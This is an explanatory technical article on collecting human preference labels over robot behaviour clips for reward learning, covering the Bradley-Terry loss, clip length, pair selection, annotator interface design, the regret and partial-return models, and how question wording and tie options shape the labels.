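# Collecting human preferences over robot behaviour clips: comparison, ranking and rating formats, and the selection and checking of annotators

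## How does a judgement about two robot clips become a training signal?

Preference-based reinforcement learning trains robots using people's judgements about which of two pieces of behaviour is better. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a program tries out actions, receives a number called the reward after each one, and gradually changes its behaviour to increase the total reward. Somebody has to write the formula that produces the reward. In preference-based learning, a neural network replaces that formula. People watch pairs of short recordings and pick the better one, and the network learns from their choices to produce the reward.

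The *policy* is the program that chooses the robot's actions from what it observes, such as camera images and joint angles. A *trajectory* is the full record of observations and actions in one attempt at a task. A *segment* is part of a trajectory, which the *annotator* watches as a short video clip and judges. The *reward model* is the network that learns from annotators' judgements to predict how good the robot's behaviour is.

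### Why a reward is hard to write

A reward formula is easy to write for some tasks. If a simulated robot should run to the right, the reward can be its speed in that direction. A formula for folding clothes is harder to write. In *Freeform Preference Learning for Robotic Manipulation* (Torne, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026), a robot arm made three folds in a pair of shorts, and annotators judged its attempts in ten respects: the quality and wrinkles of each fold, the alignment of the finished garment, the speed and smoothness of the movements, and any damage to the surroundings. To write a formula for this task, a programmer would have to measure all ten from camera images and decide how many extra wrinkles to accept for a faster fold.

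Rewarding only success gives the robot very little to learn from in a long task, since most early attempts earn nothing, and it ignores how the robot does the job. Torne and colleagues also trained policies on success labels to lay a table. These policies learned to put the items in the right places, but they often dropped the plates. *How to Peel with a Knife* (Lin, Deng and colleagues, 2026) describes a related difficulty with peeling vegetables. It notes that the thickness of a peel has a clear geometric definition, but that its continuity and evenness depend on human perception, and observers may weigh these qualities differently.

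A person who cannot write the reward can sometimes demonstrate the task instead, and where even that is too hard, they may still recognise good behaviour when they see it. *A Bayesian Approach for Policy Learning from Trajectory Preference Queries* (Wilson, Fern and Tadepalli, 2012) proposed showing an expert two short runs from the same starting state and asking which came closer to the desired behaviour, although a program played the expert in the experiments. *APRIL* (Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag, 2012) was motivated by swarms of robots, where the goal is defined for the whole swarm and nobody knows what reward a single robot should get. In this method, the expert sees each new trajectory in full and ranks it against the best one so far.

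### The training loop

Both of these papers dealt with small problems. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) applied the idea to deep neural networks in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, and current practice developed from their procedure. They tested it on eight simulated robot tasks and seven Atari games, and hid the true reward for each from the learning program.

The loop begins with an untrained policy moving the simulated robot more or less at random while the software stores the trajectories. Christiano and colleagues removed hints about the task from the simulation. In the standard version of several of these tasks, an episode ends when the robot falls over, which reveals that falling is bad, so they made all episodes the same length. They also dropped the usual penalty for large motor torques, because a person watching a video cannot see torque.

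The software then draws pairs of segments, each one or two seconds long. In the conference version of the paper, Christiano and colleagues specify that the segments come from the robot's latest behaviour and almost never start from the same state. An annotator may therefore have to compare a robot struggling to get up from the floor with one in mid-stride. The software draws ten times as many pairs as it will show, and keeps those for which the predictions of three separately trained reward models differ most.

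The annotator watches both clips and gives one of four answers: the first is better, the second is better, "tie", or "can't tell". Contractors who did not know the algorithm gave most of the answers on the robot tasks, taking three to five seconds per pair on average.

The software then fits a reward model to the answers collected so far. An ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm trains the policy, treating the reward model's output as if it were the true reward. Because that output changes as new answers come in, Christiano and colleagues chose policy-gradient algorithms, which adjust the policy directly in the direction of higher reward and tolerate a changing reward. The improved policy produces new trajectories, and the software cuts new segments from them for annotators to judge. Acting, judging and fitting run in parallel, so the robot can keep acting while an annotator decides.

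The reward model makes this arrangement practical. Systems of this kind need hundreds or thousands of hours of experience, too much for people to review, and the annotators gave feedback on less than 1% of it. On the robot tasks, policies trained with 700 human comparisons per task nearly matched those that ordinary reinforcement learning produced from the true reward, although each human-labelled result comes from a single training run. The researchers also taught a simulated one-legged robot, Hopper, to do backflips, a behaviour for which they saw no clear way to write a reward. This took 900 comparisons and less than an hour of their own time. For the Atari games, they estimated that 5,000 labels would cost about $36 at the US minimum wage, compared with roughly $25 for computing.

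### From an answer to a number

An annotator judges a whole clip, but reinforcement learning needs a reward at every time step. The reward model therefore gives each step a score based on the observation and action at that step, and the clip's score R is the sum of its step scores.

The Bradley-Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952, turns two such totals into a probability. If the clips score R₁ and R₂, the probability that an annotator prefers the first is

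P₁ = exp(R₁) / (exp(R₁) + exp(R₂)) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(R₁ − R₂)))

and the probability of the opposite choice is P₂ = 1 − P₁. Equal scores give 0.5, and the further R₁ rises above R₂, the closer P₁ comes to 1. Christiano and colleagues liken this to the Elo ratings of chess players, where the difference in points between two players yields the chance that one beats the other. Because only the difference counts, comparisons never settle where the zero of the scale lies: add the same constant to every step of two equally long clips, and P₁ stays as it was. The software therefore shifts the rewards to an average of zero, and also fixes their spread, before the policy trains on them.

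The software records each judgement as a pair of numbers, μ₁ and μ₂. A preference for the first clip becomes (1, 0), a preference for the second becomes (0, 1), and a tie becomes (0.5, 0.5). If the annotator answers "can't tell", the software discards the comparison. Some researchers also discard ties. Torne and colleagues, for example, let annotators call two trajectories equivalent but drop those labels.

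The loss measures how badly the reward model predicted an answer:

loss = −(μ₁ ln P₁ + μ₂ ln P₂)

Here ln is the natural logarithm. The loss is small when the model gave a high probability to the person's answer. Fitting the reward model means adjusting the network's weights to minimise the sum of these losses over the stored comparisons.

Suppose the model gives the first clip a total of 2.0 and the second a total of 1.0. The difference is 1, so P₁ = 1 / (1 + exp(−1)) = 0.731. The next step depends on the annotator's judgement of the two clips.

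| Annotator's answer | Label | Loss | Pull on R₁ − R₂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| First clip is better | (1, 0) | 0.313 | +0.269 |
| Second clip is better | (0, 1) | 1.313 | −0.731 |
| Tie | (0.5, 0.5) | 0.813 | −0.231 |

The last column is μ₁ − P₁, the slope of the loss with its sign reversed. It shows in which direction and how strongly one answer pushes the gap between the two scores. An answer that agrees with the model widens the gap a little, while one that disagrees pushes much harder the other way. A tie also affects training, because it pushes the two scores together, and its loss reaches its minimum of 0.693 only when they are equal.

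Christiano and colleagues did not use the formula quite as it stands. As the gap between two scores grows, the plain formula puts the chance of a contrary answer ever closer to zero. People are not like that. They press the wrong key or look away for a moment even when the better clip is obvious, so some constant rate of error remains however lopsided the pair. The researchers therefore assumed that an annotator answers at random 10% of the time. In the example the probability becomes

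0.9 × 0.731 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.708

which is a small change. It matters far more for lopsided pairs. If the scores differ by 10, a contrary answer costs a loss of 10.0 under the plain formula and only 3.0 under the adjusted one, because the predicted probability of either choice can no longer fall below 0.05. A single slip on an easy pair then does limited harm to the reward model. The figure of 10% is an assumption, though, and not a measured error rate.

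One comparison gives information only about the difference between two clips' total rewards, and in the simulated robot tasks each 1.5-second clip covered between 15 and 60 time steps. If an annotator disliked a clip in which the robot stumbled and then recovered slowly, the reward model can learn which of the two mattered only from other comparisons, where similar movements appear in different combinations. With several hundred labels and a flexible network, the model can easily fit accidents of the sample. To guard against this, Christiano and colleagues held back a fraction 1/e of the data, about 37%, to check each reward model against answers it had not trained on, and they averaged the output of three models.

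### Why annotators keep labelling while the robot trains

Christiano and colleagues found that the reward model performed poorly when it learned only from comparisons gathered at the start of training, although collecting all the labels first would be simpler. In the video game Pong, two paddles knock a ball back and forth, and a player scores when the opponent misses. With early labels only, the policy sometimes learned to avoid losing points but never to win any, which led to extremely long volleys that repeated the same sequence of moves.

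A scripted annotator, a program that answers from the known true reward, supplied the labels in these tests, so human error cannot explain this failure. The failure occurred because labels collected early in training cover only unskilled behaviour, and the reward model learns only the part of the true reward that such behaviour reveals. As the policy improves, it reaches situations that no annotator has judged. The model's scores there are guesses, and training pushes the policy towards whatever behaviour scores highly. Fresh comparisons of the latest behaviour correct these guesses before they have shaped the policy too much.

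The policy needs a usable reward from the start, so most of the labels cannot be left until late in training. For the robot tasks, Christiano and colleagues gathered 25% of the comparisons from the untrained policy, then reduced the labelling rate in proportion to 2,000,000 / (T + 2,000,000), where T is the number of time steps so far. The rate falls to half after two million steps and to a quarter after six million. Human annotators followed this schedule only roughly. They signed up for time slots in a spreadsheet, and the server sometimes ran out of clips to give them. The researchers attribute the irregular progress of one robot, Hopper, to a single contractor who departed from the usual schedule.

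Labels collected early in training can be uninformative. An untrained robot arm, for example, mostly moves aimlessly, so there is little reason to prefer one clip over another. *SPEAR* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) takes its comparisons from a vision-language model, a network that processes images together with text, and uses the same kind of model to write a rough starting reward from simple measurements such as the distance between objects. The policy trains on this reward until it stops improving, then switches to the reward model, which has meanwhile been learning from comparisons. In a test with simulated answers, the starting reward and added periods of random movement together raised the final success rate from about 25% to 88%.

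### Preference labels on real robot arms

A physical arm cannot practise for thousands of hours, and work from 2025 and 2026 adapts the loop accordingly. Torne and colleagues think proximal policy optimization, a widely used policy-gradient algorithm, needs too much experience for real robots, so they work in rounds. Annotators compare recorded attempts, the reward model and then the policy train on the stored data, and the arm makes new attempts for the next round. Each of their four tasks took 239 to 325 comparisons. Wu and colleagues ran the loop online on a Mobile ALOHA robot, with 20 comparisons after every ten attempts and 500 to 720 per task, but a vision-language model made all of them. Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026), in *Robometer*, built comparisons automatically because human preference labels are too scarce for a reward model meant to serve many robots and tasks. For instance,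 they paired a successful attempt with a failed one, or a video with a version that runs partly backwards. Lin and colleagues fitted their reward model to one expert's ratings of peels. *OHP-RL* (2026) treats a person's intervention while the robot is learning as the preference. Other groups use comparisons only to rank finished policies. In *RoboArena* (2025), evaluators carried out more than 600 paired runs on real robots without knowing which policy was which. Nguyen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *RoboColosseum*, collected 5,699 such comparisons at 124 sites, although they compute their main ranking from whether each robot completed its task.

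## Which clips should annotators see, and what should they be asked?

### How long should a clip be?

Longer clips show more of what the robot does, but they take longer to judge. Christiano and colleagues chose clips of one to two seconds based on how long people needed to judge them. With very short clips, annotators took a while to understand the situation, so shortening the clips further would have saved little time. Beyond a certain length, judging time rose in proportion to clip length, and they chose the shortest clips for which this was true.

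They also found that longer clips were much more helpful per clip, but much less helpful per frame of video. An annotator gives one answer however long the clips are, so with longer clips that answer has to cover more movements.

Very short clips have little advantage. When Christiano and colleagues cut the clips to a single time step on the simulated robot tasks, they concluded that they would need significantly more comparisons to get the same results. Single frames also save hardly any time, because people compare short clips almost as quickly. Whole trajectories take much more time per comparison. Christiano and colleagues collected about a hundred times as many comparisons as Akrour and colleagues, whose expert judged complete runs, in less than ten times the human time.

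A clip of one or two seconds is long enough to show whether a simulated robot is running or falling, but often too short for a task with several stages. In the video game Qbert, where a character hops between blocks to change their colour, the policy that Christiano and colleagues trained on human labels never got past the first level, and they suspect that the short clips confused people. A 1.5-second clip of a robot arm reaching for a can might end before the arm grasps it. Lyu, Das and colleagues (2024), in *FARPLS*, therefore showed complete attempts at moving a can, up to eight seconds long. With an ordinary interface, their participants took about 12 seconds per pair, roughly three times as long as Christiano and colleagues' contractors took with short clips. Torne and colleagues also have people judge whole trajectories, by separate criteria.

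### Comparing clips that start in different situations

Suppose one clip shows an arm moving smoothly towards a can, and the other shows an arm fumbling as it lowers a can into the bin. An annotator could reasonably prefer the first clip for its smoother movement or the second because the arm is closer to finishing the task. The software cannot determine the reason from the answer alone.

Wilson and colleagues avoided this problem by starting both runs from the same state. Christiano and colleagues could not, because they had no way to reset their simulations to an arbitrary state. They accepted that different starting points make the answers harder to interpret, and tried to address this in their written instructions. The instructions told contractors to choose the clip in which "better things happen" and to judge only events they saw. For the Atari games, the instructions added that it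 did not matter how the player had got into its situation, for instance whether it had more lives left or had reached a later level. Contractors were to treat a clip as average play if the player was already dead when it began, but to count a death during the clip as bad.

These rules fit the reward model described earlier, which adds up only the rewards for steps inside the clip. But annotators who follow them have to ignore whether the robot is in a good position when the clip ends, which people normally care about.

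Two clips are easier to compare when they start from the same state, because neither robot has a head start. This is simple to arrange in a small simulation. On a physical robot, somebody has to put every object back in its place before the second attempt, and clips cut from the middle of two long attempts will rarely start from the same state.

### Which pairs should the software choose?

There is usually far more recorded behaviour than anyone can label. The simplest way to choose clips is to draw pairs at random. The software can instead look for pairs whose labels would give the reward model the most information, such as pairs on which several reward models disagree. The table shows three invented pairs and the probability each of three reward models assigns to the first clip being better.

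| Pair | Predictions of the three models | Average | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9, 0.9, 0.9 | 0.9 | 0 |
| B | 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| C | 0.9, 0.5, 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.107 |

Choosing by disagreement selects pair C, where the variance is highest. At least one of the models must be badly wrong about that pair, and the annotator's answer will show which. In pair B, all three models predict that the clips are about equally good, so an answer may add little. A related method, entropy sampling, scores pairs only by how close the prediction is to 0.5. If it uses the models' average prediction, it scores B and C the same.

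Christiano and colleagues found that choosing pairs by disagreement led to worse performance than random choice in some tasks. A scripted annotator gave the answers in this test, so the pairs cannot have hurt performance by being too hard for people to judge. The researchers call their method a crude approximation and would prefer to estimate how much each answer would help the learner, which is harder to calculate.

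*Query-Policy Misalignment in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2023) offers one explanation for wasted labels. Its experiments use PEBBLE, a popular method that stores old behaviour and rescores it whenever the reward model changes. Choosing segments at random or by disagreement between reward models often picked ones that the current policy no longer produced. For example, after a robot arm has learned to grip a cup, the reward models may still disagree about old clips in which it waved about at random. Labelling those clips improves the reward model in situations that the arm no longer encounters. The proposed remedy is to choose segments from the policy's most recent behaviour.

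This cannot fully explain Christiano and colleagues' result, since their clips already came from recent behaviour. Another possible explanation is that the variance of only three predictions is a poor guide to which clips to show. Three networks' predictions can differ widely for a rare, odd movement that matters little to the task.

Other researchers have had better results. Lee and colleagues compared sampling methods and found that disagreement reliably produced the best policies, so *Sample-Efficient Preference-based Reinforcement Learning with Dynamics Aware Rewards* (2024) uses it in all its experiments. In *LEMUR*, Adikari, Peng and colleagues (2026) went back to random choice. They trained simulated robots from the answers of several scripted annotators with conflicting aims, and entropy sampling gave only a modest gain. They focused instead on varying the behaviour available for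 selection. Before labelling begins, the robot explores, earning a reward for reaching states unlike those it has already visited, so random pairs cover a wide range of behaviour.

The case for clever selection is therefore weaker than one might expect, and it depends on the task and the stored clips. Checking that the pairs include the robot's current behaviour is certainly worthwhile. Scripted annotators also don't reproduce the difficulty people can have comparing nearly identical clips. A person may hesitate, guess or get bored, while a program compares such clips as easily as very different ones.

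### What the camera leaves out

Annotators can judge only what the video shows. It leaves out motor torque, and sometimes the robot itself moves out of the frame. In Christiano and colleagues' pendulum task, the pole could swing off the side of the screen, so contractors were told to expect many "can't tell" answers. If one pendulum was visible and upright while the other was out of sight, they were to prefer the visible one.

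Worse, a camera can make bad behaviour look good. OpenAI's 2017 account of this research describes a robot gripper that only appeared to grasp the object. An annotator who favours such a clip honestly reports what the video shows. The reward model then learns to score the false grasp highly, and the policy learns to repeat it. More labels on clips from the same camera will not correct the mistake, since the clips mislead every annotator in the same way.

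The best camera position depends on what annotators need to see. All twelve people Lyu and colleagues interviewed preferred the front view for watching the arm move cans. For still pictures of particular events, the researchers used a view from above to show how close a can came to the table's edge, the front view to show its highest point, and a third position to show collisions. None of these views shows contact force, which several participants said they would consider if the system reported it.

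### FARPLS: helping annotators notice details

FARPLS is a web-based system for comparing videos of robot arms. Lyu and colleagues designed it after watching twelve people use the ordinary interface, which shows two videos side by side. The participants in this first study were 19 to 28 years old, and most knew little about robotics. Each compared 36 pairs of clips in which a simulated arm picked up one of six cans and put it in a bin. Afterwards they watched a recording of their own screen and explained how they had decided.

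All the participants put either safety or efficiency first. They judged safety by things such as collisions and the distance to the table's edge, and efficiency by the time taken and the length of the path. Many also mentioned smoothness and how the gripper held the can. Some had no interest in more technical measures. One ignored the arm's tilt and cared about whether the can was safe and the task took an acceptable time.

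The interviews revealed three difficulties:

- **Forming criteria.** Participants did not know what the robot could do or what counted as normal. One began by treating it as a serious fault when the arm knocked a can over, because he assumed that the arm could not then pick it up. Later he saw it do exactly that, and gave collisions a different priority. Others could not say whether a path was long, as they had no idea how long paths usually were.
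- **Overlooking details.** One participant missed a small collision between the can and the table. Another did not know which joints used most power, and so could not judge the arm's power use.
- **Staying focused.** The clips all showed the same simple task, and one participant called the work "incredibly tedious". Many kept asking how many pairs were left.

The changing criteria are a particular problem for training a reward model, because even a careful annotator whose standards shift halfway through a session will give contradictory answers.

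FARPLS addresses each of these difficulties. To help annotators form criteria, the software groups similar trajectories and first shows pairs from different groups, so that they soon see the range of the robot's behaviour. Pairs with small differences come later. The order also depends on which kinds of pair the annotator has already seen and where other annotators have disagreed.

To draw attention to details, the software measures eleven features of each trajectory, such as speed, contact force and grasp angle. It finds the feature on which a clip is the most standard deviations from the average, and charts where both clips fall among all the recorded trajectories. Annotators can also jump to keyframes, which are important moments such as a collision, the pick-up or the release. If both clips contain the same kind of event, clicking its button replays the two moments together.

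To keep annotators attentive, the software repeats an earlier pair after about every ten new ones. Annotators who give the same answer as before see a message praising their care. Those who give a different answer see a suggestion to take a break.

Lyu and colleagues then tested the system with 42 new people, 21 using FARPLS and 21 using the ordinary interface. Each person compared 105 different pairs made from 30 trajectories, plus ten repeated pairs to measure consistency. The ratings in the lower part of the table are on a scale from 1 to 7.

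| Measure (average) | Ordinary interface | FARPLS | Clear difference? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same answer to a repeated pair | 79% | 89% | Yes |
| Total labelling time | 1,350 s | 1,877 s | Yes |
| Mental workload | 3.28 | 3.00 | No |
| Confidence in own labels | 4.81 | 5.29 | No |
| Ease of forming criteria | 4.67 | 5.62 | Yes |
| Boredom | 4.95 | 4.19 | Yes |

People using FARPLS contradicted themselves on repeated pairs about half as often as people using the ordinary interface. They took 39% longer but did not find the work more demanding. People using the ordinary interface were nearly as confident in their answers, which suggests that people are poor judges of their own labelling.

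They also missed several features. When the researchers went through the list of features with them afterwards, 18 of the 21 said they had not noticed power use and 14 had not noticed contact force, neither of which is visible. But eight had also missed the orientation of the can and gripper, and seven had missed the speed, both of which they could have seen. Everyone had noticed collisions.

Whether FARPLS produces better robots is unknown, because Lyu and colleagues did not train a reward model on the labels. The gain in consistency was one more matching answer out of ten, and consistent answers can still be wrong. An annotator who always picks the faster arm will be perfectly consistent but may ignore everything else. The highlighted features might also cause some of the consistency, since annotators may repeat an answer if they see the same chart each time a pair returns. Lyu and colleagues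 tested the ordering, charts, keyframes and messages as one package, so we can't tell which of them helped.

The extra time also means fewer labels. In 1,877 seconds, someone using the ordinary interface could label about 160 pairs instead of 115. A project with plenty of annotators might do better with the additional labels. FARPLS makes most sense where the important differences are easy to miss or do not appear in the video, since more labels from people who cannot see a difference will not reveal it.

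### Do people judge the reward or the decision?

Charts and keyframes show annotators what happened in a clip, but annotators still have to decide how much weight to give to where the robot ends up. The usual training method assumes they give it none, because it predicts their choices from the total reward within the clip, the *partial return*. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2022) proposes using *regret* instead, which measures how far the robot's behaviour in the clip falls short of the best possible behaviour.

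For a task in which each action always has the same result, they define regret as

regret = V(start) − (R + V(end))

R is the partial return. V(start) is the highest total reward the robot could earn from the start of the clip until the task is over, and V(end) is the same quantity measured from the end of the clip. Regret is zero if every action in the clip was the best available, and each mistake adds to it.

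Suppose a robot has to reach a charging station five steps away. It loses 1 point with each step, so the best possible total from here is −5. The table shows three ways it might take its first two steps.

| Clip | Behaviour | R | V(start) | V(end) | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Two steps towards the station | −2 | −5 | −3 | 0 |
| B | Two steps away from it | −2 | −5 | −7 | 4 |
| C | Two steps away, picking up an item worth 1 point | −1 | −5 | −7 | 3 |

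Clips A and B have the same partial return, so the usual formula gives each a 50% chance of being preferred. Most people would surely choose A. Regret predicts this, because A's regret is 4 points lower, which gives it a probability of 1 / (1 + exp(−4)), or 98%. The two theories give opposite predictions for A and C. C's partial return is one point higher, which gives A a 27% chance. But A's regret is 3 points lower, because the item is not worth the detour, and this gives A a 95% chance.

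Regret also takes account of clips that begin in different situations. Knox and colleagues give the example of a car speeding towards a brick wall, in a clip that stops just before the crash, so the car has not yet lost any points. In another clip, a car escapes an equally dangerous position with only a scrape, which loses it some points. Partial return ranks the first clip higher, while regret ranks the second higher because the driver avoided the crash.

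To find out which theory fits real answers better, Knox and colleagues recruited people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. The participants learned a game in which a delivery van moves around a ten-by-ten grid. Reaching the destination earned 50 dollars, hitting a sheep cost 50, and each move cost 1 or 2 depending on the road. Coins earned a dollar and roadblocks cost a dollar. Participants played the game and then compared 40 to 50 pairs of short paths. After excluding people who had misunderstood the task or seemed inattentive, the researchers had 1,812 answers from 50 people.

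They measured how well each theory predicted answers they had held back, using the same kind of loss as in reward-model training. Guessing gives a loss of 0.69, partial return gave 0.62 and regret gave 0.57. When two paths had the same difference in partial return as other pairs, people still tended to favour the path that improved the van's position more, so they clearly considered where the van ended up. Neither theory predicts individual answers very well, though. Regret's loss corresponds to giving people's actual answers a probability of roughly 57%, compared with 54% for partial return.

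The choice of theory had a larger effect on learning when labels were scarce. With about 18 to 90 answers, reward models based on regret led to near-optimal driving more often than those based on partial return. With about 180 or more, both always reached that level, although regret usually still did slightly better. The researchers had collected a second batch of pairs only to help partial return, because without them it produced policies worse than random driving. The choice of pairs therefore, if anything, favoured partial return in the comparison.

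Knox and colleagues also prove that partial return can leave the goal undetermined, because adding a constant to the reward at every step does not change comparisons between clips of equal length. In the charging example, rewards of −1 and +1 per step would give the same predictions for clips A and B, but a robot that receives +1 per step can collect more reward by never arriving. Making all episodes the same length, as Christiano and colleagues did, prevents this problem because the constant then adds the same amount to every run.

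To judge regret, an annotator needs some idea of what the best behaviour would look like. The people in this study had played the game and could see the whole map, whereas someone watching a robot arm fold a shirt for the first time may not know whether a pause is a mistake or necessary preparation. Regret is also harder to compute than a sum of rewards, because the software must estimate the best possible total for every reward function it considers during training. The experiment gives good reason to doubt that people simply add up rewards, but it used a delivery van on a small grid, so its results may not hold for physical robots.

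### How training and wording change the answers

If people do not answer as the training method assumes, researchers can change the method or try to change the answers. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) took the second approach in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*. They used the same delivery game and taught everyone its rewards beforehand, so that any shift in their answers would come from how they judged the paths and not from different goals.

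In the first experiment, one group saw the partial return beside each path, another saw the regret, and a control group saw neither. Each group had about 40 people. Nobody told the participants to use the numbers, but their answers moved clearly towards whichever one they were shown. The reward models trained on those answers generally improved as well. The numbers can't be shown outside an experiment, because anyone who could calculate them would already have the reward function.

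Next, the researchers taught people to calculate partial return or regret themselves, using examples and practice with feedback, and then took the numbers away. Each group had ten people. Their answers again shifted clearly in the intended direction. The trained robot improved with regret but did comparatively badly with partial return, even though people were now following the theory more closely. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues attribute the poor result to the problem of undetermined goals. Training people to answer as the software assumes they will is of little use if those answers carry too little information.

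The training did not always carry over to a new task. When the researchers taught people with the delivery van and then had them judge a spaceship with different rewards, training in partial return still changed the answers, but training in regret did not. The participants trained in regret reported more trouble concentrating and following the method, and the researchers suspect that learning a difficult calculation and then a new game tired them out. Training in regret also had less room to improve the answers, because people's answers already fitted regret fairly well without any training.

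Finally, the researchers changed only the question. They tested this in the ordinary game and in a version with tunnels that carried the van to a random exit, so a good decision could have a bad result. The neutral question in both was "Which path do you prefer?", and each group had nine or ten people.

| Game | Question | Intended focus | Change compared with the neutral question |
|---|---|---|---|
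| Ordinary | "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" | Partial return | Small but statistically significant shift as intended |
| Ordinary | "Which path reflects better decision-making?" | Regret | Slight shift as intended, not significant |
| Tunnels | "Which path reflects better decision-making?" | Regret | No significant shift |
| Tunnels | "Which path do you prefer to start with?" | Reward in the clip and the van's final position, including luck | No significant shift as intended, but a significant one towards regret |

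The last result suggests that intuition is an unreliable guide to choosing a question. The researchers wanted people to consider where the van ended up, luck included, but people's answers were closer to regret, which judges the decision and leaves luck out. The effects were small and the groups of people tiny, so these questions are not ready to use as they are. But even the weaker results suggest that two research teams could show people the same clips, ask slightly different questions and train robots that behave differently.

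Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues see this as improving communication, though it could also be seen as steering annotators. Their description is fair for their experiment, because everyone had learned the same reward function and the only issue was how to express it in a choice between two paths. The researchers could also check the trained policy against that function, so they would find out if a question produced worse driving.

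Real preferences can't be checked this way. Someone who prefers a slow, gentle robot may choose differently when the question mentions "immediate outcomes", and nobody can look up which answer was closer to what they wanted. Detailed instructions can even replace the annotator's judgement altogether. For Ant, a simulated four-legged robot, Christiano and colleagues told contractors to rank clips first by whether the robot was standing upright and to use speed to the right only to break ties. On this task, human labels produced better results than a scripted annotator that knew the true reward, apparently because the rule about standing upright gave the robot a useful intermediate goal. The labels therefore mostly reflected the researchers' idea of what Ant should learn first, rather than the contractors' own preferences.

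Telling annotators which behaviour to favour is fine when researchers know the goal and need people to recognise it in a video. If the purpose is to discover what people like, such an instruction gives the answer away. A neutral question only partly solves this, because annotators then apply their own criteria, as the interviews for FARPLS showed. Researchers can at least keep the wording the same for all annotators and publish it with the labels. Testing two versions on a small set of clips would show how much the wording affects the labels.

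### When annotators disagree with the score

Annotators do not simply follow a reward shown on screen, even when it comes from the true reward function. In *Residual Reward Models*, Cao, Rogel-García and colleagues (2025) asked five volunteers to train a simulated arm to open a window. The volunteers gave 400 answers per training run, in batches of 20. The interface showed each clip's total reward above it, which the volunteers could use when they could not decide. The researchers asked them to avoid ties.

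In one kind of comparison that Cao and colleagues illustrate, most volunteers preferred the clip with the lower total reward. The researchers explain that a high-scoring clip can still look clumsy or indirect to a viewer. The formula for this task rewards the robot at every step for having its hand near the handle and the window near its open position, but it has no term for smooth or direct movement. A clip that begins with the window almost open can therefore score well even if the arm achieves little.

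The volunteers may have judged how much progress the arm made, as regret would predict, or they may have cared about the style of movement, which is not part of the formula. The study cannot separate these explanations. It also does not report how many volunteers chose the lower-scoring clip or how often this happened, so it does not show that people usually reject the score. Because the score was visible throughout, some of the remaining answers may have been based on it rather than on the video. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues found this effect when they displayed partial return. Hiding the score would be a safer way to learn what people think of the movement itself.

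## What does a pairwise choice capture, and what does ranking more clips add?

When an annotator watches two clips of a robot arm and picks the left one, the label records only which clip they preferred. It doesn't show how much better that clip was, or whether either clip was good. The label would be the same if the left arm set a cup down neatly while the right arm threw it across the room, or if both arms dropped the cup and the left one dropped it from slightly lower.

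*Learning Reward Functions from Scale Feedback* (Wilde, Bıyık and colleagues, 2021) points out that a pairwise choice provides at most one bit of information. One bit is the information gained from the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely beforehand. Most real choices provide less. If the software can predict the answer with 90% confidence, the answer adds only 0.47 bits on average. Mistakes also reduce the amount. An annotator who picks the wrong clip one time in ten supplies at most 0.53 bits per choice, however well the software selects the pairs.

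Researchers can try to get more information from annotators by allowing more detailed answers about each pair, or by choosing the pairs so that the answers together form a ranking.

### Ties, forced choices and sliders

The table compares four sets of answers. The information figures are upper limits, reached only if all the answers are equally likely and annotators make no mistakes. They cover only answers that the software keeps.

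| Allowed answers | Most information per answer | Effect on the training data |
|---|---|---|
| Left or right | 1 bit | Every pair gets a winner, even if the annotator saw no difference |
| Left, right or equal | 1.58 bits | Some labels pull two scores together |
| Left, right, equal or cannot compare | 1.58 bits | As above, but pairs that nobody could judge drop out |
| Slider with 21 positions | 4.39 bits | Each pair gets a winner and a strength, on a scale that varies between people |

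For *PAWS*, Taranovic, Celik and colleagues (2026) asked ten people, none of them authors, to compare clips of a simulated arm pressing a button or opening a door. Each person judged 50 pairs per task by forced choice, with no button for a tie.

When two clips are equally good, an annotator who is forced to choose picks at random, and the two possible labels average out to the label for a tie. The random effects on the reward model would largely cancel out over thousands of such pairs, but may not over 50.

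Taranovic and colleagues trained a separate policy on each person's 50 answers, so each policy had at most 50 bits of human judgement to learn from. On door opening, the better version of their method succeeded 86% of the time on average, compared with 74% for behaviour cloning, which imitates recorded actions. Three established preference-based methods did worse than behaviour cloning, at 55% to 64%. So whether the 50 forced choices helped depended on the training method. Nobody had a tie button, so the experiment can't show whether one would have improved the results.

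Researchers who allow ties must decide how to count them. Shi, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Hand-centric Human-to-Robot Trajectory Transfer from Video Demonstrations*, asked ten people to compare clips of a robot arm doing eleven tasks. In one clip of each pair, the arm followed a path that software had worked out from a video of a human hand, and in the other, a person had steered it by remote control. Participants did not know which was which. They marked their preference on a scale from −100 to 100, where 0 meant no preference.

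The paths from human videos won 69.68% of all comparisons and 80.4% of those that did not end in a tie, which implies that about 13% were ties and remote control won about 17%. If participants had been forced to choose and had split the ties evenly, the paths from videos would have won 76%. The same opinions could therefore give a win rate of 70%, 76% or 80%, depending on how ties are handled.

Shi and colleagues also report a normalised preference score of 59.6. If this score runs from 0 to 100 with 50 as the neutral point, the participants' preferences were frequent but mild, which the win rates alone would not show. The study used the answers only to judge demonstration quality, not to train a reward model.

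Christiano and colleagues trained on the pairs that people marked "equal" and discarded those they marked "cannot compare". Without a "cannot compare" button, an annotator who cannot see the robot may well press "equal", and training on that label will pull the two clips' scores together although nobody has judged them.

Wilde and colleagues replaced the buttons with a slider. Its ends mean a strong preference for one clip or the other, and its middle means no preference. They assume the reward is a weighted sum of expert-chosen features, so the software only has to find the weights.

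Suppose the features are speed and smoothness, and the left clip is two units faster but one unit less smooth. Its advantage is

2 × (weight of speed) − 1 × (weight of smoothness)

If the annotator picks the left clip, the software can infer only that this number is positive, so a unit of smoothness must be worth less than two units of speed. Many combinations of weights satisfy that inequality. If the annotator leaves the slider in the middle, the software can infer that a unit of smoothness is worth exactly two units of speed. Any slider position short of the ends gives an equation like this, which rules out far more combinations than an inequality does.

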